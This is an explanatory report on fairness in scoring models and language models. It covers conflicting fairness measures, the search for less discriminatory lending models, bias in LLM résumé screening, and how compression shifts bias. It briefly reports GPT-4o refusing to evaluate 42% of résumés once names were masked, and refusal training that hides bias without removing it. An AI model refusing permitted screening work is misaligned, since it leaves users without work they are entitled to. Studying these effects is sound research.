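The number λ determines how much accuracy the builder will give up for a smaller gap. Suppose the prediction error is the average squared distance from the original approval rates of 70% in the north and 40% in the south. With λ = 1, the best compromise is to approve about 61% of northerners and 49% of southerners, which leaves a gap of 7 points between A and B. A larger λ would shrink the gap further, but the lender can't determine the right value by calculation.

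Adjusting the threshold doesn't change the model. Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores above 60, and that 75% of the people in A who would repay a loan get one, but only 60% of those in B. The lender could lower B's cutoff until 75% of the people in B who would repay also get loans. Hardt and colleagues call this goal equal opportunity. The lower cutoff would also give loans to more people in B who won't repay. To set it, the lender has to know who would have repaid, and it has no such records for the people it rejected.

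All of these methods require data on group membership. Reweighing and penalties need it only during training, but separate cutoffs need it for every new applicant, which can be unlawful. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), a law firm's report on an American lending platform, explains that US lending laws, with limited exceptions, forbid using a protected trait as a variable in a credit model.

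### When two measures of fairness conflict

COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica concluded that the program was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of Black and White defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend.

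Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings were correct and that the second made the first unavoidable. For any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program rates low-risk.
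- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend whom it rates high-risk.

The equation follows from counting people. If the program has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 2,000 people, it correctly flags 70% of each group's reoffenders. Because 80% of its flags are correct, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
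|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 1,000 | 400 |
| Correctly rated high-risk | 700 | 280 |
| Wrongly rated high-risk | 175 | 70 |
| People who don't reoffend | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False-positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

Among people who won't reoffend, those in the first group are four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as those in the second, although the program's ratings are equally reliable for both groups. If a high-risk rating meant three years in prison instead of one, people in the first group who would not have reoffended would serve an average of about three months longer than those in the second.

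A builder could equalise the false-positive rates, but only by making the PPV or the FNR unequal. To lower the first group's false-positive rate to 4.4% without changing its PPV, the program would have to miss 82.5% of that group's reoffenders. If the builder instead let the second group's rate rise to 17.5% without changing its FNR, half of the people flagged in that group would be flagged wrongly. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

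In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. Even if PPV and FNR were equal for both groups, this difference would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, which widened the gap. However, the reoffending rates come from official records, which uneven policing may have skewed.

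Lenders face a similar choice. In *Modernizing Fair Lending*, Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) argue that the law has focused too narrowly on equal approval rates and interest rates, and has neglected whether a model predicts creditworthiness equally well for each group. A lender could close an approval gap and still be poor at predicting which members of group B will repay.

The equation is arithmetic, so it applies to a judge who sorts defendants by instinct as much as to a model. The judge can avoid thinking about it, but a builder who sets out to repair a model has to choose a measure, which critics can then dispute.

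### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Builders can also look for a different model that does the job as well with a smaller gap. Two models can each be right about 900 of the same 1,000 applicants but wrong about different people, so one may reject many more members of B than the other. Researchers call this model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and Kim, 2024) argues that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model almost always exists. In their view, it makes little sense for a firm to call its model "necessary" if it could have found such an alternative with reasonable effort.

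Under US law, a claimant can win a disparate impact case by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the firm's needs equally well. Proving that a model is such an alternative is harder than it sounds. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes a useless rule that would pass a purely numerical test. The rule accepts everyone in the firm's old data who turned out well, and everyone who has applied since. It is perfectly accurate on the old data and shows no gap between groups on the new data, but it can't help the firm choose among future applicants.

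Builders normally catch such rules by testing the model on held-out data, but Laufer and colleagues point out that a court has none left. They conclude that judges need a standard of reasonableness that considers, among other things, whether the proposed model is much more complicated than the original. They also prove that finding a less discriminatory model can be computationally intractable in the worst case, but argue that this rarely matters in practice. In their experiments, randomly generating alternative models sometimes reduced the gap on new data without loss to the firm.

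An advocacy group had complained that the lending platform Upstart might penalise graduates of historically Black colleges by using education data. In December 2020, Upstart agreed to let Relman Colfax test its model as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, but the model approved Black applicants less often. The monitor also identified an alternative that would have reduced the disparity and would probably have been viable.

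Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, but the two could not agree on what "equally good" means. Any measurement of accuracy is uncertain. If a model is right about 80% of 1,000 test cases, for example, its true accuracy could easily be between 77.5% and 82.5%. The monitor wanted Upstart to accept an alternative model if its accuracy was likely to fall within the current model's range. Upstart replied that this would compromise accuracy too much. The monitor warned that if an alternative has to match the original's measured score exactly, lenders may rarely or never adopt one.

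The monitor's warning is persuasive, but Upstart's worry has some merit. Two models tested on the same applicants can be compared more precisely than their separate ranges suggest, and a lender that accepted a slightly worse model at every update could eventually lose a lot of accuracy. According to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*, Upstart offered its own alternative, which it said could substantially reduce the disparities, but the monitor did not validate this.

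An employer can't generate 100 equally good recruiters and hire the fairest. It could compare its existing recruiters and give more work to those with the smallest gaps, but it would need hundreds of decisions from each to tell them apart.

### Instructions, hidden names and refusals

An employer that rents a language model can't reweight its training data or change its training objective. If the model scores applicants, the employer could still set separate cutoffs, but it would face the same legal risk as a lender that did so. Karvonen and Marks found that editing a model's activations worked better than giving it instructions, but editing requires the model's files. Most employers are therefore left with changing what they send to the model.

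*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (June 2026) tested two ways of doing this. The researchers had 60 American résumés rewritten in the standard Japanese format and gave each one to five models under 12 male and 12 female first names, all with the surname Sato. The models scored each candidate from 1 to 10 for a management job and a clerical job. Candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average.

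The researchers then told the models, in Japanese, to ignore the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The gap was still 0.14 points, and all five models favoured women by a statistically significant margin. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, had shown no significant bias before the instruction. The study tried only one wording, and the results are still consistent with a modest benefit, because the 95% confidence interval for the change in the gap runs from a reduction of 0.07 points, about two-fifths of the gap, to an increase of 0.02.

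Hiding the names inevitably removed the gap, because the male and female versions of each résumé were then the same text. (The models still gave different scores to 17% of these identical pairs, but that was noise.) The test confirms that the names had conveyed the candidates' gender, but it doesn't show that hiding names would be enough in a real company. A standard Japanese résumé includes a photograph, and a women's college or a hobby can also reveal gender. Replacing the name with a marker also made GPT-4o refuse to evaluate 42% of the résumés.

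*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that instructions did not reliably reduce gender bias in older models either. It tested models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, asking them to explain their answers, to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion, or to do both. Asking for explanations also lowered the share of candidates the models would hire, by between 15% and 40%. Most of the models were more willing to hire women but recommended paying them less, so an employer that adjusted every answer in men's favour would have reduced the hiring bias but worsened the pay bias.

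Developers can train a model to refuse to answer questions about which social group is better or worse at something. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) found that in ten open-weight models, such refusals conceal biased preferences without removing them. A test that counts every refusal as a fair answer would therefore wrongly show that the training had worked. Models don't usually refuse to screen résumés, so the training may do nothing to protect job applicants from the bias.

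### Changing people's minds

Mullainathan's doubts about implicit bias training have some support. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai et al., 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Implicit measures record a bias without asking people about it, for instance by timing how quickly they sort words about different groups into "good" and "bad". The procedures could shift these measures, though often by less than 0.3 standard deviations. They generally changed behaviour only trivially, and the meta-analysis found no sign that changes in the implicit measures led to changes in behaviour.

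These results are discouraging, but they are weaker evidence about workplace training than people often assume. In 82% of the samples, all the participants were university students. Most studies used a single short session, such as an exercise that paired a group with positive words, and only 3% of the samples went through an intensive programme of several sessions.

*Prejudice Reduction* (Paluck, Porat and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 418 experiments from 2007 to 2019 on reducing prejudice, leaving out most prejudice about gender. The average effect was 0.36 standard deviations, which would move someone's feelings towards Black people from 40 to about 48 on a scale of warmth from 0 to 100. But the average was 0.61 in the fifth of studies with the fewest participants and 0.19 in the fifth with the most. An effect of 0.19 would move the same person only to 44. This suggests that small studies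 with disappointing results often went unpublished.

Good evidence on diversity training was especially scarce. Paluck and colleagues found only six experiments, with an average effect size of 0.30. The two largest experiments averaged 0.07. Only one of the six tested the training as a large company would run it.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *What reduces prejudice in the real world?*, a meta-analysis limited to field experiments, found that attitudes towards minority groups improved by an average of 0.37 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.19 to 0.56. Paluck and colleagues point out that Americans' average warmth towards gay people rose from 31 to 61 between 1984 and 2016, about three times the average effect in their experiments. But an employer that wants fairer hiring this year can't wait three decades, and warmer feelings don't guarantee fairer decisions.

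### Changing how people decide

Organisations can reduce discrimination without changing what their staff think. Paluck and colleagues note that a growing number of field experiments have changed how people behave towards other groups without changing their attitudes. Kline and colleagues also found smaller racial gaps at companies with signs of a central personnel department, which suggests that procedures matter.

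The best-known procedure is the structured interview, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. The British government recommends it to employers in *Use fair and structured interview techniques*. Structure makes it harder for an interviewer to chat with one candidate about a shared hobby and question the next one harshly. Meta-analyses have found fairly small differences in interview ratings by race and gender, particularly when interviews are structured. This is promising, but the studies mostly compare different employers and applicants, so they don't prove that structure caused the smaller differences.

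*Bias in Context*, a meta-analysis of hiring experiments, argues that even small biases in evaluations have large consequences for who gets hired. Suppose two groups are equally good, their ratings follow a bell curve, and interviewers mark one group down by 0.2 standard deviations. If the cutoff admits the top 10% of the favoured group, 6.9% of the other group will pass, which is 69% of the favoured group's rate and below the four-fifths threshold. The same arithmetic applies to models. The Japanese study's gap of 0.16 points was about a tenth of the typical spread in scores, but at the same cutoff it would reduce the men's chance of passing from 10% to about 8%.

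Some procedures help whether a person or a model makes the decision. An employer can hide applicants' names from both recruiters and models, and give them the same written criteria.

### How well Mullainathan's claim holds up

For simple scoring models, the claim is mostly right. Builders can identify the target, change it, retrain the model and measure the result, and the new rule then applies to every case. No programme for changing people's attitudes offers that much control. Mullainathan adds that the researchers who studied the health program offered to help health systems build an unbiased version for free, and many of them accepted. But this depends on the builder having data on group membership and a reasonable measure of the true outcome, and wanting to fix the problem. The dispute at Upstart shows that even a cooperative company with access to a fairer model may not adopt it. And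 if base rates differ between groups, a repair that satisfies one critic may be unacceptable to another.

For language models, whether the claim holds depends on who makes the repair. A developer, or anyone else with the model's files, can edit activations and measure the result, which no one can do to a recruiter's brain. An employer that rents the model can give it instructions, but these did not work reliably in the studies by Karvonen and Marks or in the Japanese experiment. In this respect, a rented model is more like Mullainathan's photographer than the camera. The employer still has one advantage over someone managing a biased recruiter, because it can test the model on thousands of paired résumés and switch to another model if the results are bad.

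Mullainathan's comparison is also a little unfair to people. It compares an engineering repair with attempts to change "hearts and minds", when the closer human equivalent would be a change in procedure, such as fixed interview questions. Studies of models and of people also measure different things. Those on models mostly report gaps in scores or decisions, while only 7% of the outcomes that Paluck and colleagues reviewed were measures of behaviour. To compare the repairs properly, researchers would have to give recruiters and models the same biased hiring task, apply the best available repair to each, and measure how much of the gap remained.

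## What compression does to a model's bias

Mullainathan's claim that biased models are easy to fix assumes that a corrected model stays corrected. This is reasonable for a program like the one that selected patients for extra help, because giving it a new target changes the model that hospitals run. But a language model often reaches its users in a different form than its developer tested. Large models are expensive to run, so companies and individual users shrink, or compress, them first. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) calls compression a standard tool for meeting limits on memory, speed and energy. Compression changes a model's weights, so it might undo a repair that depended on the old ones.

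### Pruning, quantization and distillation

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Suppose a lender's model multiplies four inputs by four weights and adds up the results to get an applicant's score. The weights range from −0.80 to 0.70, and the lender wants to store them in 4 bits, which can represent only the 16 whole numbers from −8 to 7. The basic method that Caldeira, Neto and colleagues (2024), in *Model Compression Techniques in Biometrics Applications*, set out begins by working out the size of each step:

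s = (0.70 − (−0.80)) / (7 − (−8)) = 0.1

The computer divides each weight by s, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and stores that. When the model runs, the computer multiplies the stored numbers by s.

| Input | Original weight | Stored number | Weight after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.70 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Debt | −0.80 | −8 | −0.8 |
| Years in current job | 0.32 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Payments into a savings club | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

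Suppose 1% of applicants belong to a savings club, and most of these members are from one ethnic minority. The last input is 5 for members and 0 for everyone else. The original model gave each member 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 points for these payments, and the rounded model gives them nothing. The average loss across all applicants is 0.002 points, which would hardly show up in an overall test. Rounding can also favour a group. If the original weight had been 0.06, it would have been rounded to 0.1, and each member would have gained 0.2 points.

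Pruning sets some weights to zero. The simplest version removes the smallest ones, so pruning half of this model would delete the weights for years in the job and the savings club. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) describes a more careful method called Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input in some sample data. An input that is 5 for 1% of people and 0 for the rest has a typical size (root mean square) of √(0.01 × 25) = 0.5. Its weight of 0.04 would get an importance of 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, so Wanda would delete it early too.

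Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student has its own weights, so the teacher's weights don't have to be rounded or deleted.

The savings vary a lot. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared all three methods. Storing the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in 4 bits reduced it from 15.0 to 5.4 gigabytes. Deleting half of the weights regardless of their position saved no space, because the file still stored the zeros, and barely made the model faster. Deleting two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that some chips can exploit, let the model process about 70% more text per second.

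### Blond men and women in celebrity photographs

Much of the concern about compression and bias goes back to *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020). The researchers used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 features, to train models to decide whether a person was blond. Hair colour and sex are strongly related in these photographs, with blond women making up 14% of the training data and blond men only 0.85%. Because two training runs can produce different models by chance, the researchers trained 30 models at each level of compression.

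Pruning 95% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. The table shows the rate of each kind of mistake, averaged over ten models.

| Mistake | Original | 95% pruned | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who aren't blond, labelled blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 49.5% |
| Women who aren't blond, labelled blond | 4.12% | 4.39% | 6.3% |
| Blond men, labelled not blond | 62.65% | 67.92% | 8.4% |
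| Blond women, labelled not blond | 19.09% | 26.78% | 40.3% |
| All mistakes about men | 2.37% | 2.95% | 24.5% |
| All mistakes about women | 7.15% | 8.92% | 24.7% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise that false positives rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women. They link this to the shortage of blond men in the data and argue that compression preserves overall performance by giving up accuracy on rare cases. This would make sense for a model that has lost most of its capacity and must still keep its average error low, since errors on such a small group barely affect the average.

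The figures for men and women fit this explanation less well than the headline suggests. A false positive is a mistake about a man who isn't blond, and such men are common in the data. Blond men are the rare group, but the share of them that the models missed rose by only 5 percentage points, compared with 8 points for blond women. The models already missed most blond men before pruning, so they had less room to get worse. Total mistakes rose by about a quarter for both sexes. The results by age are more convincing, since total mistakes rose by 49% for older men and only 8% for younger men.

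Hooker and colleagues also proposed a way to find the affected cases without knowing anyone's sex or age. They compared the most common answer from the 30 original models with that from the 30 compressed ones, and flagged every photograph where the two differed. If 20 of the 30 original models label someone blond but only 12 of the pruned ones do, the majority has changed and a person should check the photograph. A second version ranks photographs by how much the votes changed. Pruning half of the weights slightly raised average accuracy, to 94.81%, but still changed the majority answer on 638 photographs. Pruning 95% of the weights changed it on 5,057. Photographs with under-represented features made up a larger share of the flagged photographs than of the data as a whole.

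This could help an auditor who lacks the data on group membership that most repairs for scoring models require. However, Blakeney, Atkinson and colleagues point out in *Measure Twice, Cut Once* (2021) that training dozens of models is impractical for many problems and impossible for others. They add that many flagged photographs are equally hard for people to classify, so a changed answer isn't always a sign of harm.

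Later work has not consistently found that rare cases suffer most. *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* (2024) describes a 2022 study of facial expressions in which compression did not always make models less fair by gender, race or age. Wu and colleagues tested whether compression makes language models lose obscure facts before famous ones. The compressed models were still more accurate on famous facts, but on one of two sets of questions they usually kept a larger proportion of their original accuracy on obscure ones. For example, a model whose score falls from 50% to 30% on famous facts and from 20% to 16% on obscure ones has kept 60% of its original accuracy on the famous facts and 80% on the obscure ones. The pattern was less consistent on the other set. This test covered facts rather than groups of people, so it doesn't refute the results on older men, but it is evidence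 against a general rule that compression removes rare things first.

### A test in which "unknown" is the right answer

Many studies of language models use BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Its ambiguous questions leave out the information needed to answer them. For example, a question might describe a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi on a phone, then ask which of them found the phone difficult. The correct choice is "unknown", rather than the grandfather or the grandson, so a model that keeps choosing the grandfather must be relying on a stereotype about age. Other questions include a sentence that gives the answer, to test whether the model will accept evidence against a stereotype.

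Rath and Maliakkal gave 12,148 ambiguous questions to three models before and after pruning the models with Wanda. They asked each question five times and recorded how often each model chose the stereotyped answer.

| Model | Original | 50% pruned | 70% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% |

Pruning at 50% almost doubled stereotyped answers in Mistral and left the other two models nearly unchanged. Mistral's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3.5%, so a company that checked only perplexity would have thought the model was fine.

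Rath and Maliakkal describe the results at 70% as a dramatic increase in bias, but those results are harder to interpret. With three options, a model that guesses at random chooses the stereotyped answer a third of the time. Gemma chose it 33.2% of the time and "unknown" 33.7% of the time, which is what random guessing would produce. It no longer reliably answered "unknown" when it lacked the information to answer, but it also no longer clearly favoured stereotypes over their opposites. Mistral chose the stereotyped answer 51.9% of the time, which random guessing can't explain.

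### Why the studies disagree

*Can Model Compression Improve NLP Fairness?* (Xu and Hu, 2022), one of the first studies of compression and bias in language models, set out two opposing hypotheses. A large model may memorise offensive and prejudiced text, so a smaller one would retain less of it and become less biased. Or a smaller model may rely more on crude shortcuts, including stereotypes, and become more biased. Later research has found evidence for both.

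Researchers can draw different conclusions from the same numbers. *Understanding the Effect of Model Compression on Social Bias* (Gonçalves and Strubell, 2023) and *A Comparative Study on the Impact of Model Compression Techniques on Fairness* (Ramesh, Chavan and colleagues, 2023) both report how often BERT assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a nearly identical one without the stereotype. The ideal score is 50%. In both papers, storing BERT's weights in 8 bits, a form of quantization, left the gender score at 57.25% and lowered the race score from 62.33% to 62.14% and the religion score from 62.86% to 46.67%. Gonçalves and Strubell concluded that quantization can reduce bias. Ramesh and colleagues called the results across compression methods inconsistent and gave more weight to practical tasks such as detecting toxic comments, on which quantized models did slightly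 worse.

The choice of measure matters as much with newer models. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 13 benchmarks in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*. The table shows some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B, quantized with one method, AWQ, at three levels.

| Measure | Original | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for stereotyped sentences (50 is neutral) | 73.4 | 73.3 | 72.9 | 66.7 |
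| Stereotyping on ambiguous BBQ questions (0 is best) | 3.8 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Toxic continuations | 88.9% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 52.4% |
| Accuracy on a broad knowledge test | 63.1% | 62.0% | 64.8% | 42.6% |

At 3 bits, the model looks less biased on the first measure, much more biased on the second and less toxic on the third. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that quantization made the models less confident in both stereotyped and non-stereotyped sentences. If a model barely distinguishes between two sentences, its score will move towards 50% regardless of what it has learned about the groups in them. The large drop in knowledge supports this explanation. Marcuzzi and colleagues therefore trust the written answers more, which seems right, since users also see those answers.

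The effect of compression also depends on the model. In the same study, 3-bit storage left the BBQ score of Qwen2.5-14B unchanged at 2.2. In *The Impact of Inference Acceleration on Bias of LLMs*, Kirsten, Habernal and colleagues (2024) found that storing weights in 4 bits made Mistral agree with stereotypes significantly more often, but did not have this effect on two Llama models. They recommend testing each compressed model separately. *Does Compression Exacerbate Large Language Models' Social Bias?* also reports very different behaviour among Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral, and *You Never Know* (2024) found inconsistent effects in models that process both images and text.

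Von Rad and colleagues expressed each compressed model's fairness as a percentage of the original's, combining tests of stereotypes, disparaging judgments and preferences between groups. The scores ranged from 58% to 124%. After 4-bit AWQ compression, Llama kept 68% of its fairness score and Qwen 103%. Across 17 combinations of model and method, fairness scores had no significant correlation with how much ability the models kept. A good fairness score may not mean much on its own, since one pruned Llama kept 94% of its fairness score but correctly answered only 28% of the questions on a four-option knowledge test, little better than guessing.

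| Study | Pruning | Quantization | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Hu, 2022 | Not measured | Not measured | Less gender bias, no clear change on a broader test |
| Gonçalves and Strubell, 2023 | Not measured | Mostly less bias | Mostly less bias |
| Ramesh and colleagues, 2023 | Mixed, often slightly more | Mixed | Often more bias |
| Kirsten and colleagues, 2024 | Varies by model and test | Varies by model and test | Not measured |
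| Marcuzzi and colleagues, 2025 | Not measured | More in written answers, less in sentence probabilities | Not measured |
| Rath and Maliakkal, 2026 | Much more in one model, little change in two (at 50%) | Not measured | Not measured |
| von Rad and colleagues, 2026 | 58–94% of original fairness score | 67–103% | 69–124% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2026 | Up or down, depending on the group | Up or down, depending on the group | Not measured |

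None of the three methods is reliably safe or harmful. The most consistent sign of harm was in written answers from heavily quantized models, though Qwen was an exception. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) also warns that quantization may amplify or suppress bias in unexpected ways.

### What a student learns from its teacher

Distillation can give a model a bias it would not otherwise have had. If the lender in the postcode example trained a student on its model's approvals, and the student imitated them perfectly, it would reproduce the gap of 18 percentage points between groups A and B. Better records of who repaid their loans would not help, because the student would be learning from the teacher's decisions. The program at St George's acquired its bias in much the same way, by imitating decisions made by people rather than by a model.

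*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) shows that distillation can pass a teacher model's bias to its student, using models that classify faces by gender. A student that had been fair across races became unfair when it was trained to imitate a teacher that did badly on one race. Its accuracy improved overall, but less for that race.

Xu and Hu distilled GPT-2, an early language model, into smaller student models and found that gender bias fell as the students shrank. The students were also worse at predicting text, which the researchers acknowledge could have made them seem less biased. *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing* (2022) could not confirm the improvement. On most of its measures, students started out more biased than the models they were distilled from.

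Ramesh and colleagues found that the effect on bias depends on how the student learns from its teacher. They tested how often models that detect toxic comments give a harmless comment about a group a higher toxicity score than a toxic comment that doesn't mention the group. BERT did this in about 7% of pairs. DistilBERT, a student of BERT, did it in 11%, but MiniLM, which learns from different internal features of its teacher, did it in 6%.

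A setting called the temperature also makes a difference. It softens the probabilities that the student copies:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the teacher's raw score for answer i, and T is the temperature. If the teacher gives two answers probabilities of 90% and 10% at T = 1, the student is trained on 63% and 37% at T = 4. It learns that the second answer was also plausible, which the original probabilities would mostly hide. *What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, 2024) found that higher temperatures made students fairer on photographs and hate-speech data, sometimes fairer than the teacher.

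Distillation can reduce the damage from pruning. Blakeney and colleagues tested this on an image model with 100 categories, which were not groups of people. They gave the model few training examples of 15 categories, then pruned it. With pruning alone, the rate at which the model missed some categories rose by 300%. When they combined pruning with distillation, their measure of how unevenly the errors had changed fell by up to 80%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

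### Repairing a model after compressing it

None of the studies in the table deliberately removed a bias from a model and then checked whether the correction survived compression. Rath and Maliakkal came closest, testing models whose training to be helpful and safe had probably taught them to answer "unknown" more often. Pruning made Mistral give that answer less often, but Gemma kept giving it even with half its weights removed, so whether a correction survives compression may depend on the model.

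It would be sensible to compress a model before correcting its bias. Karvonen and Marks calculated their edit from a model's activations on made-up scenarios, and someone with a compressed model's files could do the same. This becomes harder when one company corrects the model and another compresses it. Von Rad and colleagues warn that retraining a compressed model for safety often isn't feasible, particularly when it has to run on a user's device.

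Models are especially hard to repair after distillation, because the text used to train the student is often unavailable. *FairDistillation* (2022) avoids this problem by using rules to correct the teacher's outputs before the student copies them, but only whoever trains the student can do this. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues developed a method for students already in use in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026). It trains the student to prefer good answers to bad ones, and penalises changes in its behaviour on text that substitutes for the original training data. In small GPT-2 students, this improved scores for truthfulness and ethics by 1.6% to 8.6%, while perplexity rose by at most 1.6%. The researchers did not test it on social bias.

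## Why standard tests miss bias in compressed models

To check that a compressed model still works, companies usually use aggregate scores such as accuracy, perplexity or an overall bias score. These scores average the model's behaviour over a whole test set, so changes in opposite directions cancel out.

Suppose a model gives biased answers to 200 of 1,000 questions. After compression, 100 of those answers become unbiased, but 100 of the other 800 become biased.

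| | Biased after | Unbiased after |
|---|---|---|
| Biased before | 100 | 100 |
| Unbiased before | 100 | 700 |

The bias score is 20% both before and after compression, although a fifth of the answers have changed. One group may now face more bias than before. If the model started with 100 biased answers about women and 100 about men, compression could have removed all those about women and doubled the number about men.

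A bias flip is a change of one answer from unbiased to biased, or the reverse. If flips affect every group alike, the compressed model is as biased as the original, but on different questions. Tests of the original are then a poor guide to how the compressed model will treat a particular case.

### Bias flips in 50 quantized models

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, quantized ten open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in five ways each. They gave all 60 versions, including the originals, about 85,000 questions from 13 datasets. They then counted flips by comparing each compressed model's answer with the original's answer to the same question, much as Hooker and colleagues had done with photographs.

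Compression hardly changed most overall bias scores. After correction for the number of tests, 11.4% of the changes were statistically significant, and models became less biased about as often as they became more biased. But even where the overall score did not change significantly, 13% to 14% of answers flipped on two multiple-choice datasets, and 21% flipped on FMT10K, a set of multi-turn conversations.

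Unlike the multiple-choice figures, the 21% depends on a language model's judgment, which makes it less reliable. Conversations have no answer key, so Hua and colleagues had LLaMA Guard 3 judge whether each reply was harmful. A graduate student checked a sample of its verdicts on other open-ended datasets. When the judge reported that a reply had changed between safe and unsafe, the student agreed 64% of the time overall, and only 40% to 55% on the worst datasets. The researchers did not check the judge on FMT10K itself.

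Uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to flip as confident ones. The researchers measured uncertainty with normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log K

Here pₖ is the probability the model gives to option k, and K is the number of options. H is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it gives every option the same probability. Probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% give an H of 0.98, while 95%, 3% and 2% give 0.21. Rounding a model's weights shifts these probabilities a little. Moving 3 percentage points from the first option to the second changes the model's answer in the uncertain case (37% against 38%) but not in the confident one.

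Hua and colleagues also trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, and more answers flipped. This suggests that uncertainty helps cause flips, though the training may have changed other things too. Anyone with the original model can calculate H to identify the answers at risk before compressing it.

Storing weights in 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of the overall scores, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

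Averages over many models also hid changes for particular groups. On BBQ, where the right answer to ambiguous questions is "unknown", biased answers about short people fell by an average of 1.1% across all the compressed models, and those about men rose by 1.6%. In the compressed versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, biased answers fell by 10.3% for short people and rose by 7% for men. The most extreme results were a 14.1% fall for short people and an 18.6% rise for men.

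The two figures in that last range come from different models, one with 14 billion parameters and one with 0.5 billion, although the paper's introduction presents them as coming from the same model. They are also the most extreme results from many combinations, so chance has probably exaggerated them. The opposite changes in Qwen 2.5 14B, averaged over its five compressed versions, are better evidence that compression can help one group and hurt another.

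### Fewer "unknown" answers

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, looked only for flips toward stereotyped answers. They stored three models at five levels of precision, from 16 bits down to 3, and asked each version 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions, five times each. They then counted how many of the questions that the 16-bit model had never given a stereotyped answer to got at least one after quantization.

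| Model | New bias at 8 bits | At 4 bits | At 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits | At 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |

The abstract gives the rise in perplexity at 4 bits as under 3% for all three models, but the paper's table shows that this is true only of Mistral. At 3 bits, perplexity rose sharply, so a company that checked it would have had some warning, but could not have told from it how much bias to expect. Mistral developed new bias on about three times as large a share of questions as Qwen did, even though Qwen's perplexity rose almost three times as much.

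The count includes only increases in bias, because a question on which the original gave no stereotyped answers can't improve. On questions where the original almost always gave the stereotyped answer, the share of such answers fell from 96% to 71% at 3 bits. Chance also adds to the count, since the original might have given a stereotyped answer if asked a sixth time. This effect is probably small, because the 8-bit versions, which are nearly identical to the originals, showed new bias on less than 1% of questions.

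Rath and Maliakkal found that the overall share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% at 16 bits to 24.2% at 3 bits, whereas Hua and colleagues found no general rise. One reason for the difference is that Hua and colleagues tested nothing below 4 bits, where Rath and Maliakkal saw the largest changes. Another is that the two papers score the same answers differently. Rath and Maliakkal report the average shares of stereotyped and "unknown" answers, and subtracting both from 100% gives the share that named the other person.

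| Answer, average of three models | 16 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped person | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Other person | 6.1% | 12.7% |
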